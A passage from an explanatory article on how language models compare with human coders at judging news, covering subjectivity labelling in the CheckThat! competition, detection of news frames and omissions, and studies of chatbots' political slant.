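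The correlation for lean would not change if GPT-4o scored every article exactly two points more Democratic than the human coders did, because it measures only whether the scores move together. A correlation of 0.800 therefore shows that the model orders articles from left to right much as the coders do, but not that it puts the centre in the same place. The choice of articles probably raised the correlation. The team took two articles from each of 25 combinations of lean and tone, so extreme articles made up far more of the sample than they would of an ordinary day's news. Errors of the same size would lower the correlation more if most of the articles were near the middle.

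Three PhD students in communication rated the articles. They know the subject, but three students from one field may well share a political outlook, in which case their agreement with the model would partly reflect a shared bias. Haider and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

The kappa of 0.603 for sentence type also combines easy and hard decisions across five labels. Quotation marks identify most quotes, and most of the sentences were neutral facts. The figure doesn't show how often the model mistook an opinion for a fact, which is what most readers would want to know.

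### The CheckThat! competition

CheckThat! is an annual set of tasks at CLEF, a European conference where research teams test their systems on shared data. From 2023 to 2025, one task was to label sentences from news articles as "subjective" or "objective". Alam, Struß and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* that fact-checkers can assess an objective sentence directly, while a subjective one may still contain a claim they can check once somebody extracts it.

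The labelling rules are not what most readers would guess. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, turned the official guidelines into instructions for a model:

- A sentence that presents factual information is objective, even if people dispute the information.
- A quotation is objective whatever the speaker says, because the task concerns only the journalist's own opinions.
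- A feeling that the author reports is objective if nobody could check it or put it more neutrally.
- Speculation is subjective, and so are predictions.
- Intensifiers, such as the "so" in "so damaged", are a sign of subjectivity.

*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from each language. It classes "But the state's budget is nothing like a credit card" as subjective. A Bulgarian sentence in which the writer recalls feeling stupid when they learned the facts counts as objective under the rule on feelings.

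The organisers scored the systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. This prevents a system from scoring well by always choosing the more common label. The English test had 215 objective sentences and 85 subjective ones, so a program that labelled every sentence objective would be right 72 percent of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.42.

Twenty-one teams took part in 2025. The organisers supplied no training sentences in Romanian, Polish, Ukrainian or Greek, so systems had to carry over what they had learned from other languages.

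| Language | Agreement between coders | Organisers' baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | kappa 0.55, before discussion | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Romanian | kappa 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Italian | alpha 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| English | alpha 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Polish | one coder only | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Arabic | kappa 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | one coder only | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Greek | alpha 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

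This is not a reliable ranking of how well models understand each language. In Greek, a program that called every sentence objective would have scored 0.45 and beaten seven of the thirteen teams. The Romanian result is high despite low agreement between the two coders, possibly because the test left out the hard cases. Only 206 of the 300 sentences the coders sampled appear in the final test, about as many as would remain if the organisers had dropped every sentence on which the coders differed.

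Some of the reference labels are also doubtful. The two Ukrainian examples that Ruggeri and colleagues print both report a politician's opinion. One, labelled "subjective", reports a vice-chancellor's view that European regulation is failing. The other, labelled "objective", reports Donald Trump saying that Europe has a big problem with immigration. Both should be labelled "objective" under the rule on reported speech.

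Elbouanani and colleagues found a similar problem in Arabic. None of their systems scored above 0.55 on the 2025 data, although the same approach reached 0.84 on Arabic data from 2023. A sentence praising the "heroes of Jenin camp" and condemning "the enemy" had the label "objective", while an announcement of a World Cup broadcast had the label "subjective". When a native speaker on the team relabelled a small sample, the score rose to 0.65.

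Random labelling errors probably do not explain the whole shortfall. In the English data, an alpha of 0.43 means that two coders agreed on roughly 77 percent of sentences. If their mistakes were independent, the majority vote of three coders would be wrong on only about 5 percent, so a system could score well above the winning 0.81. Either the systems made real mistakes or the coders' mistakes clustered on the same difficult sentences, and both are likely.

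### Prompted models and small trained ones

Teams had two main ways to build a system. They could write instructions for a large general model, or they could train a much smaller one on thousands of labelled sentences. Most chose training. Elbouanani and colleagues compared the two in English before the official test. RoBERTa, a small model that they trained, reached a macro F1 of 0.70 but found only 39 percent of the subjective sentences. GPT-4o mini's score depended almost entirely on what the team put in the prompt:

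| Prompt for GPT-4o mini | Macro F1 | Share of "subjective" labels that were right | Share of subjective sentences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request for a label | 0.54 | 32% | 67% |
| With the written rules | 0.66 | 46% | 56% |
| With the rules and six examples | 0.76 | 69% | 60% |

Doubling the examples to twelve did not raise the score. It rose only to 0.77 when one copy of the model argued for "subjective", another argued for "objective" and a third decided between them.

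The bare request is the closest of the three to what a newspaper reader types into a chatbot. With that request, two out of three sentences that the model labeled subjective were objective under the competition's rules.

Neither approach won consistently in the official test. Elbouanani and colleagues combined several prompted models with RoBERTa and came first in Arabic and Polish and third in English, but tenth in Ukrainian. Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini 14 written rules and no examples. This method won in Italian with a score of 0.81, but came tenth in English with 0.72.

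The organisers dropped the task, so no later edition shows whether newer models do better. CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF 2026* page lists three other tasks, on finding the scientific source of a claim, checking numerical claims and writing full fact-checking articles. The newest model in either team's experiments was GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, and the Media Bias Detector's figures come from a model a year older. The models on sale in December 2026 are far more capable and would probably follow a written rulebook more closely, but they still could not determine which rulebook a reader has in mind.

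### How one rule changes the right answer

An invented article of 40 sentences might contain 25 plain facts, 5 of the journalist's own opinions and 10 quoted opinions from other people. A model that labels all 15 opinions "subjective" would get a perfect score if the rules count quoted opinions as subjective. Under the CheckThat! rule, which doesn't count them, only 5 of those 15 labels would be right, and the same labels would get a macro F1 of 0.67.

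A third of this model's "subjective" labels are right, close to the 32 percent for GPT-4o mini with the bare request. Quotations may not be the main reason for GPT-4o mini's false alarms, but a model that reads well and uses "subjective" in its everyday sense could get a similar score.

Four sentences about the library cut show where the two sets of rules differ. The labels below come from applying the written definitions, not from running a model.

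| Sentence | Media Bias Detector | CheckThat! |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7–4 to cut library spending by $4 million. | Fact | Objective |
| The council gutted the library budget, cutting $4 million. | Borderline | Probably subjective |
| "This cut is a disgrace," said a librarian. | Quote | Objective |
| The closures will leave children with nowhere to study. | Opinion or borderline | Subjective |

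The plain fact is easy to classify, but "gutted" is harder. The verb makes an 8 percent cut sound close to destruction, so the rule on intensifiers favors the label "subjective". But the sentence also contains a checkable figure, and a system with only two labels has to ignore either the figure or the verb. A "borderline" label is more accurate but gives the reader little information. A chatbot that answers in sentences should do better than either approach by confirming the $4 million and explaining that "gutted" is the writer's judgment.

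CheckThat! labels a quoted opinion "objective" because it classifies sentences by the journalist's voice, and the journalist has only reported what somebody said. Another scheme labels it "quote", and many readers would call it an opinion. All three answers are reasonable, but a chatbot can mislead readers if it gives the label without explaining the rule behind it. A reader told that every sentence in an article is "objective" may not realise that half of them are angry quotations from one side.

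CheckThat! treats the prediction as the journalist's speculation. Put it in quotation marks and attribute it to a librarian, and it becomes objective.

A model can also give different answers under the same definition if the user changes how it reasons. Sahitaj and colleagues tried several methods on a sentence saying that a man named Blanco "established himself" while working for a production company. In one, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the sentence in a subjective and an objective style, judged which version was closer to the original, and chose "objective". In another, the same model argued for each label, picked the more convincing argument, and chose "subjective", because how much success counts as being established is a matter of opinion. A model asked to argue that a sentence contains opinion will usually find some, and a reader who asks "is there any bias in this?" is making much the same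 request.

### Where models and people go wrong

Sahitaj and colleagues examined 20 English sentences on which the human coders had disagreed. Many were phrased as statements of fact but used words that conveyed a judgement. Some used hostile names such as "Lügenpresse" (German for "lying press") or "Treason Lobby". Another described someone as "bribed by a globalist billionaire", which combines a checkable accusation with an insult. Terms such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion" look neutral, but readers react to them differently depending on their politics. Sarcasm also caused difficulty, as in "What could possibly go wrong?", which contains no opinion word. Coders and systems both saw the sentences without the surrounding article, which made sarcasm especially hard to recognise. The Media Bias Detector avoids this lack of context by giving the model the full text.

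Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) tested some of these weak points in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*. In 2024 they had 33 people, most of them academics, rate 100 short sentences on five-point scales, 25 each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Seven models rated the same sentences: GPT-3.5, three versions of GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mixtral. They ran GPT-4o twice, the second time with a prompt that had it play a panel of three judges.

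| Property | Alpha among people | Alpha among models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The models agreed with one another about politics and emotion much more than the people did. Five of the eight set-ups were OpenAI models, which probably learned from similar text and may share the same errors, so their agreement does not show that they are better judges. The human raters may have disagreed more partly because they worked in 18 countries, and "left" and "right" do not mean quite the same thing in Norway as in Turkey.

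On average, people and models placed the sentences at nearly the same point on the political scale. This is limited evidence of agreement, because two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about every sentence. The sentences were also easy ones, such as "Universal healthcare is essential for a just and equitable society". News articles rarely contain such plain political statements.

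The clearest difference was in emotional intensity, which people rated at 3.44 on average and models at 3.19. GPT-4's average rating was almost identical to the human one, and GPT-3.5's was the lowest, at 3.00. If a chatbot has the same tendency, it will underrate how heated an article feels to readers.

Everybody did badly on sarcasm. GPT-4 rated the sentences as more sarcastic than people did, with an average of 4.36 against 3.75, and its ratings were inconsistent when the team repeated the test. But one of the supposedly very sarcastic sentences was "You've really outdone yourself this time", which could be sincere praise, so raters should disagree about it when they have no context.

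### Opinion as a matter of degree

Much of the trouble with the library sentences comes from forcing each one into one of two categories. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can place texts on a scale instead. One of its three datasets contains 3,499 short statements by members of US House committees. The scale runs from statements that present facts or ask for information to opinionated statements made to send a political message, which political scientists call grandstanding.

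Online workers had already compared these statements two at a time and chosen the more opinionated one. Licht and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that statement $i$ beats statement $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two scores. If one score is higher by 1, workers should choose that statement about 73 percent of the time. The method then finds the scores that best fit all 38,348 comparisons.

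Licht and colleagues then asked five open models from the Llama and Qwen families to rate each statement from 1 to 9. The models tended to give the same few numbers again and again. On a related task, rating how negative campaign advertisements were, Llama 3.3 70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. To get finer scores, the team looked at the probability $P(k)$ that the model assigned to each possible rating $k$ and took the weighted average:

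$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

A model that gives a 60 percent probability to a rating of 3, 30 percent to a 4 and 10 percent to a 7 would normally answer "3". Averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gives 3.7, which also reflects the probability the model gave to 4 and 7. Weighting helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one rating, as Llama 3.3 70B usually did.

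Telling facts from grandstanding was the hardest of the three tasks. The best prompted model's ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ranking, compared with 0.92 for the negativity of advertisements and 0.87 for fear of immigration in survey answers. GPT-4o's results were comparable to those of the open models. DeBERTa, a small model, matched the best prompted result after training on 500 of the workers' comparisons and reached 0.78 after training on all of them.

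Even the best systems predicted fewer than 70 percent of the workers' individual choices between two statements, though many pairs were presumably so close that the workers themselves would have disagreed. A chatbot's ratings don't show users this uncertainty. If a chatbot rates the deficit story 3 out of 9 for opinion and the closures story 6, the order may well be right, but the three-point gap could come as much from the model's tendency to give certain numbers as from the articles.

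## Can models identify how a news story is framed?

When given a clear definition of a frame, language models can recognise it about as well as people who apply the same definition without conferring, but not as well as people who confer. Their answers are erratic when a user asks only whether a text is framed. They also struggle to detect what a writer left out, and framing often works by omission.

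Finding a frame can mean deciding whether a text is framed, picking its frames from a codebook, or discovering frames that nobody has listed. Jumle (2026), in *Clash of the models*, calls the search for predefined frames "detection" and the search for new ones "identification". Although the tasks should get harder in that order, models do worse than expected on the yes-or-no decision because the question "is this framed?" leaves much undefined.

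### Is the text framed at all?

A good judge has to recognize when a text contains none of the frames it is checking for. Jumle trained a coder, who labelled 2,959 paragraphs from web pages about Swiss national votes and found that 68 percent contained none of the five listed frames, which included "conflict" and "economic".

Pastorino and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each of 2,594 American headlines about gun violence was framed. A headline counted as framed if the dataset's original coders had tagged it with at least one of nine aspects of the issue, such as gun rights or mental health, and about half did. The study was revised in 2026, but it used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results are mostly of historical interest.

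With the prompt "Decide whether this claim is framed", GPT-4's F1 score for finding framed headlines was 64.96 out of 100. With a reworded prompt it fell to 47.40, although accuracy rose slightly, from 58.4 to 60.6 percent. The published scores imply that this happened because GPT-4 called far fewer headlines framed, about 25 percent under the new wording compared with about 69 percent under the original. Its ability to tell framed headlines from unframed ones changed little. Even the higher F1 score is below the 66.5 that a program would get by calling every headline framed.

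Adding a definition of framing to the prompt made GPT-4's performance more consistent across prompt wordings, with F1 scores of 65.36 for one wording and 57.03 for another. Its highest score was 70.41, with a prompt that gave eight examples covering varied aspects of gun violence and asked it to explain its answer.

GPT-4 also tended to mistake emotional language for framing. It labeled the headline "This list of lives lost in mass shootings grows longer" as framed because the wording evoked empathy and sadness. The dataset, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 all labeled it as not framed. GPT-4's label is defensible, because "grows longer" presents the deaths as part of a continuing problem, but its reason is poor. A plain report of a funeral is sad without promoting any view about guns. A model that makes this mistake will warn readers about upsetting stories and miss framing in calm ones, such as the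 deficit story about the library cut.

Some of the apparent errors came from the dataset. Pastorino and colleagues reviewed 1,300 of the headlines and found 134 with debatable labels, such as "Shopify bans sale of certain firearms, accessories", which the original coders had labelled as framed. On those 134, GPT-4's F1 score was 3.60, which means it agreed with the label on about two of the 85 headlines coded as framed. It scored 75.81 on 134 clear cases. Because the labels were debatable, the low score reflects their quality as much as GPT-4's ability.

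The results were better on a new set of 157 headlines, all labeled by one expert, about subjects from weather to migration. GPT-4 was right 80 percent of the time when given eight examples on other topics and asked to explain its answers. FLAN-T5 Large, a smaller model trained on gun violence, had been right 79 percent of the time on that subject but was right only 69 percent of the time on the mixed set. The mixed set was probably easier than a normal day's news, because its framed headlines came from a website that collects examples of framing, and such a site will tend to pick blatant ones.

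### Framing that a researcher put there on purpose

Disputes over labels matter less if the researcher does the framing. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) had a model, GLM-5.2, write nine altered versions of each of 60 English news articles, keeping the facts the same and recording every edit. Some versions used more loaded words, such as saying the council "gutted" the library budget. Others changed the grammar to make someone more or less prominent, as in "the council will close two branches" instead of "two branches will close". The rest reordered the information, for example by opening with the stadium subsidy.

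Liu then told three models from 2026 that an article might or might not have a problem and asked them to identify any framing and its direction.

| Result | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-Plus | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered articles flagged as framed | 17% | 25% | 75% |
| Altered articles with type and direction both right | 13% | 13% | 31% |
| F1 for loaded wording | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| F1 for changes of prominence in the grammar | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
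| F1 for changes of order | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The edits came in three types and two directions, so someone who knew an article had been altered would get both right 17 percent of the time by guessing at random. DeepSeek and Qwen did worse, partly because they could also answer that nothing was wrong. Kimi found much more of the framing, but it also flagged three-quarters of the unaltered articles. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning modes did not fix the problem.

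Some of those false alarms may be correct, since the unaltered articles were condensed versions of real news, which has framing of its own. But this can't explain why the models missed so many of the deliberate edits. All three models did best on loaded wording, which a reader can spot in a single sentence. Framing through the order of facts is harder to detect because no individual sentence is slanted, so the model has to consider why one fact comes before another.

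Liu also had each model rewrite the altered articles with as little framing as possible. The rewrites kept the facts fairly well but undid only 4 to 7 percent of the recorded edits. Models undid just 7 percent even when they had correctly named the type and direction of the framing. These figures probably understate the improvement, because a rewrite could make an article fairer without undoing the recorded edits. Still, a reader who asks a chatbot for "a neutral version" of the closures story may well get blander wording with the same emphasis.

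### Choosing frames from a codebook

The most thorough comparison of how people and models identify news frames is Kunjar and colleagues' November 2025 study of mpox coverage. They collected 3,314 articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States, published by 131 outlets between May and October of that year. Two of the researchers read 100 relevant articles closely and wrote a codebook of seven frames, listing the problem, cause, moral evaluation and remedy that each one promotes.

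The same two researchers then coded 100 articles, marking whether each frame was present in each one. Their average kappa was 0.57. They discussed their disagreements, coded again and reached 0.84. The models received written instructions but no worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, reached 0.63. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which are both small enough for researchers to run on their own hardware, reached 0.52 and 0.46 respectively.

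| Frame | Articles with the frame | People, first round | People, after discussion | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 12 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Human-interest stories | 9 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Public health failure | 19 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Global relations | 10 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Broader health issues | 21 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
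| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 31 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Claude's score of 0.95 on racial disparities reflects one disagreement in 100 articles, and the researchers' own 0.90 reflects two, so the difference is too small to show that Claude did better on that frame. Claude's 0.42 on epidemic preparedness is a much bigger problem, because it implies that Claude was wrong on roughly a quarter of the articles.

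Claude mostly failed where the two researchers had at first disagreed. In the first round, they agreed least on epidemic preparedness, global relations and broader health issues, and Claude scored no higher than 0.51 on any of these. Epidemic preparedness covers both calls for aggressive action and resistance to it, so a coder has to recognise the debate rather than one side's vocabulary. The exception is sexual stigma, which the researchers agreed on fairly well from the start. Claude scored 0.47 on it, while DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled articles, scored 0.61.

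The reference labels may partly explain that exception. The first author alone assigned them, and also labelled the articles used to train DeBERTa. DeBERTa could therefore have learned that author's labelling habits, including any missing from the codebook, while Claude had only the written rules.

The 0.57 is how often two people agreed with each other before discussion, when both sets of labels still contained plenty of mistakes. The 0.63 is how often Claude agreed with one person's labels after discussion had removed many of those mistakes, which made the labels easier to match. Claude's higher figure therefore doesn't establish that it outperformed people who hadn't talked. The 0.84 isn't a fair target either, because it comes from two people who wrote the codebook together and then talked through their disagreements. A better comparison would have been a third trained person, given only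 the codebook and scored against the same final labels.

The kinds of error differed too, with Llama and GPT-OSS reporting far too many frames. Kunjar and colleagues suggest that these models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a frame is present, and may not closely follow a long codebook, including its notes on when not to use a frame. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, splitting each frame into simpler questions and giving the models human feedback all failed to improve the results meaningfully.

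The models had trouble with framing even though they could tell what the articles were about. Claude reached a kappa of 0.88 on the simpler question of whether an article was mainly about mpox, and a decades-old method that ignores word order reached 0.90. A chatbot's fluent summary of a story's subject is therefore weak evidence that it has understood the framing.

### When ten people choose six frames

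Models do worse when they have to choose from a longer list of frames. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the definitions of 14 general frames and 700 texts about immigration from the Media Frames Corpus, 50 for each frame. With a plain prompt, the model chose the corpus's label for 28 percent of the texts. This rose to 36 percent when the prompt told it to summarise the text, name at least two possible frames and compare them before choosing. Random guessing would give about 7 percent.

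People also scored low on this task. Ten annotators, mostly graduate students, each chose a main frame for the same ten texts. Together they picked three to six different frames per text, and only 32 of their 100 choices matched the reference label. On one text, nobody matched it. By the last stage of their work, the original coders were settling disagreements by discussion, whereas these ten people worked alone after a short introduction and a practice question. The ten texts were also chosen deliberately rather than at random, so 32 percent is not a fair estimate of human performance on all 700. Still, the result shows that a score of 36 percent is hard to interpret on its own.

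Many of the model's errors were close to the reference label. It labelled 17 of the 50 "policy prescription" texts "political", and an article about a fight over an immigration bill could reasonably be either. The annotators also found most of the model's explanations sensible, rating them about 4 out of 5 on average, even though the team had picked five of the ten texts because the model's answer differed from the reference label. The explanations may have revealed a second legitimate reading, or any fluent argument for a frame might have scored as well. The study didn't test this by including bad arguments.

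### Which people did the model beat?

Headlines about models outperforming people at this kind of work are usually true, but the people in question vary a great deal.

The best-known result is from Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. In spring 2023 they gave GPT-3.5 and crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the same instructions for coding tweets and news articles. GPT-3.5 was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, measured against labels from trained political science students.

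This study is weaker evidence about news framing than its fame suggests. The team tested a 14-frame codebook only on tweets, because their attempt to have people code those frames in news articles had failed. For news, the framing task was to decide whether an article presented social media moderation as a problem, a solution or neither. The team measured accuracy only on texts where two trained coders agreed, which removed many of the hard cases. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer when rerun on 91 to 97 percent of texts, while pairs of trained coders agreed on 79 percent, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

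*LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 university students with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest from 2024, on 210 full news articles about the debts of Spanish towns. The tasks were to list and count the towns mentioned, and to say whether the article criticised the municipal government, who made the criticism and whom it targeted. Blame is a large part of many frames, but the study did not test the identification of frames themselves. All four models scored higher than the students on every task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best.

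The students were a fairly weak benchmark. They worked for course credit and typically spent about six minutes on each article. Two students who read the same article agreed on whether it contained criticism only 58 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for two expert readers. The experts also agreed with one another somewhat more than the best models agreed with the experts' final labels.

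*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tests the newest models in these comparisons. The three authors, all PhD students, and 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, coded 100 texts for each of 14 published political science studies. Each task was a yes-or-no question about one concept, such as whether a text uses moral rhetoric. Most of the texts were not news. The authors did not discuss hard cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked.

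On the seven tasks where people agreed with each other most, their average alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, alpha among people was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers did clearly worse than the models.

| Study | People in the comparison | Who did better |
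|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | Crowd workers | The model |
| Bermejo and colleagues | Students working for course credit | The models |
| Nakamura and colleagues | PhD students who did not confer | About even |
| Kunjar and colleagues | Researchers who wrote the codebook and conferred | The researchers |

The tasks and models differ, so the table is not a controlled experiment, but the pattern makes sense. In the lower rows, the people knew more about what the codebook's authors had in mind, and a model given only the written rules lacks that knowledge.

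Clearer written instructions can improve agreement on framing. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models also improved, to between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small older models got worse. Human feedback, by contrast, did little for the models in the mpox study. One possible reason for the difference is that the rewritten codebook covered a single concept, whether a text discusses a foreign adversary's domestic politics, while the mpox coders had to settle seven frames that each combined several ideas.

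How researchers settle disagreements between coders also affects how well a model scores. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two coders labelled the stance of 153 items, such as whether an item blamed someone or reassured readers. They disagreed on 67 of them, for a kappa of 0.48. A third analyst resolved all 67 by applying the codebook's decision rules consistently, and the language model's kappa against the resulting labels was 0.89. The model may be very good at this task, but labels made by strictly applying written rules should also be the easiest for a model to reproduce. The model still missed about 17 percent of the items that blamed someone, and blame may be the part of a frame that readers care about most.

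### Frames that nobody has listed

A reader who asks a chatbot how a story is framed gives it no list of frames, so the chatbot has to come up with them itself. Kunjar and colleagues tested a version of this by having a language model read 100 articles, note recurring ideas, group them and write its own codebook of frames. Their main model for such experiments was Llama 3.1 8B. The model's codebook had 11 frames, which covered five of the seven the researchers had found. An older method that groups articles with similar meanings covered four, but it described each group only with keywords that a person then had to interpret.

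Five out of seven is a decent start, but frames with similar names differed in what they covered. The model proposed a frame called "global health cooperation", which seemed to match the researchers' "global relations". The model's frame was about obstacles to health care around the world, while the researchers' also included the argument that America should look after itself first. An article making that argument would count under the researchers' codebook but could be missed under the model's. When the team had the same model label articles with each codebook, the labels differed.

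This is hard to score because even two competent researchers starting from scratch would write different codebooks. The model's six extra frames might be padding, or the researchers might have overlooked them. A user can fairly ask the chatbot to define any frame it names and point to the sentences that support it, so that someone else can check whether the label fits.

### Why omission is the hardest case

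Every article leaves out most of what happened. An omission matters only when the missing fact would change how a reader understands the event, so a judge has to know the fact and decide how important it is. Even Liu's carefully controlled test doesn't cover omissions, because its rules forbid adding or deleting facts.

Researchers have made the most progress with headlines, because the information a headline leaves out is in the article. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a method in which a model interprets a headline and picture, then compares that interpretation with the full context. The preview counts as misleading if the context overturns the first impression of what happened, who was responsible or how serious it was, but not if it only adds detail. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave consistent labels for more than 84 percent of previews. The researchers kept only the cases on which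 the two agreed, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the borderline cases where a reader would most want help.

Headlines also influence the models that judge them. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the framing of Chinese news headlines changed how misleading and how severe four Chinese models judged them to be. Giving the models the article text reduced the bias in their severity judgments by 54 to 80 percent, but an article doesn't come with a similar text to help models judge its own framing.

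One substitute is the reporter's source material. *What's in the News?* (2025) proposes tracing copied and paraphrased passages between articles and their sources, to show what each outlet kept, dropped or added. If both library reporters had used the council's budget paper, such a system could show that the deficit story left out a line about branch closures. It couldn't detect the omission if the council had kept the closures out of the budget paper.

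Other systems rely more on the model's judgment of what coverage should include. *NewsLens* (2026) has models describe an event from a progressive and a conservative point of view, then lists what each account omits and what both omit. For coverage of Kashmir, the items missing from both regularly included independent verification of casualty figures and the long-term prospects for diplomacy. Those are sensible things to want, but a model could list them for almost any armed conflict without reading the coverage, and independent casualty figures may not have existed to report.

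*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) goes further and tries to infer the intent behind an omission. A model sorted the omissions that the system had identified in 1,000 English and Chinese news articles into eight types, including missing background, missing comparisons, missing consequences and missing accountability. The list is a useful set of prompts for readers, but it is shaky evidence about the articles because a model produced both the omissions and the categories. Some of the definitions also assume that the writer left something out deliberately, when the reporter may have lacked space or time.

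Given only the deficit story, a careful model could flag that the article doesn't explain how the cut will affect library services, which would point a reader in the right direction. To learn about the branch closures, the model would have to search the web, where it might find the closures story. Even with both stories, it would have to judge whether the $5 million stadium subsidy belongs in an article about libraries. The librarian would say it obviously does, while the finance chair would call the subsidy a separate budget line.

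## Do models' political leanings affect how they judge news?

Most tests of leading models on American politics find that their answers lean left, but there is far less evidence that this slant changes how they judge news articles. There is stronger evidence that telling a model who wrote a text can change its verdict, sometimes drastically.

Testing a model's political opinions can't replace testing how it judges news. A chatbot might side with the librarian when asked about the budget cut and still describe both library stories fairly. It could also decline to give any opinion about libraries and then call only the closures story slanted.

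### Ways of measuring slant

The oldest way to measure a model's political leanings is with a questionnaire. The model agrees or disagrees with a list of political statements, and a researcher plots the result, for example on the Political Compass, an online test with one axis from left to right and another from authoritarian to libertarian. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reviews studies of this kind. In one, 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Compass. In another, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendum questions. Scores that change this much with the type of question are a poor guide to what a chatbot will write for a newspaper reader, who will probably ask it other kinds of questions.

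Newer tests have the model write freely. Some researchers ask people to rate the answers for slant. Others send the model matching requests from two political sides and compare the answers, or ask for many kinds of text on many issues and record which side each text takes. The results of all these methods also reflect how much a model adjusts to whoever seems to be asking.

### American readers see a left slant

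Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven.

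The Democrats' ratings are more informative than the Republicans'. The hostile media effect might lead Republicans to see a left slant even in balanced answers, but it should lead Democrats to see a right slant.

People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises unbiased output. On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In one slanted answer, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that human life is always valuable. It left out victims' families and the question of deterrence, framing the issue by omission as a reporter might. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and said they trusted them more.

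The *Washington Post* tested six models in June 2026. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, and DeepSeek's model also leaned strongly left. Grok and Gab's Arya, which have a conservative image, leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both political perspectives 93 percent of the time. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises the results for ChatGPT and Gemini in the same way.

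In both tests, Google's models were close to balanced and OpenAI's were not. DeepSeek's results differed between the tests. It may have changed in the year between them, or it may do worse when a test counts one-sided answers than when readers rate how slanted an answer feels.

### Six models and the Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested models on Swedish politics before the September 2026 parliamentary election. They took 97 policy proposals from voter guides, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a press release. Each combination had three versions: one they called neutral, one asking for support and one asking for opposition. Between 30 July and 12 August, they sent all 24,717 prompts to each of six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5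 Pro, Mistral Large, GPT Chat Latest and Grok 4.3. They got 148,302 responses, about 1 percent of which were blank.

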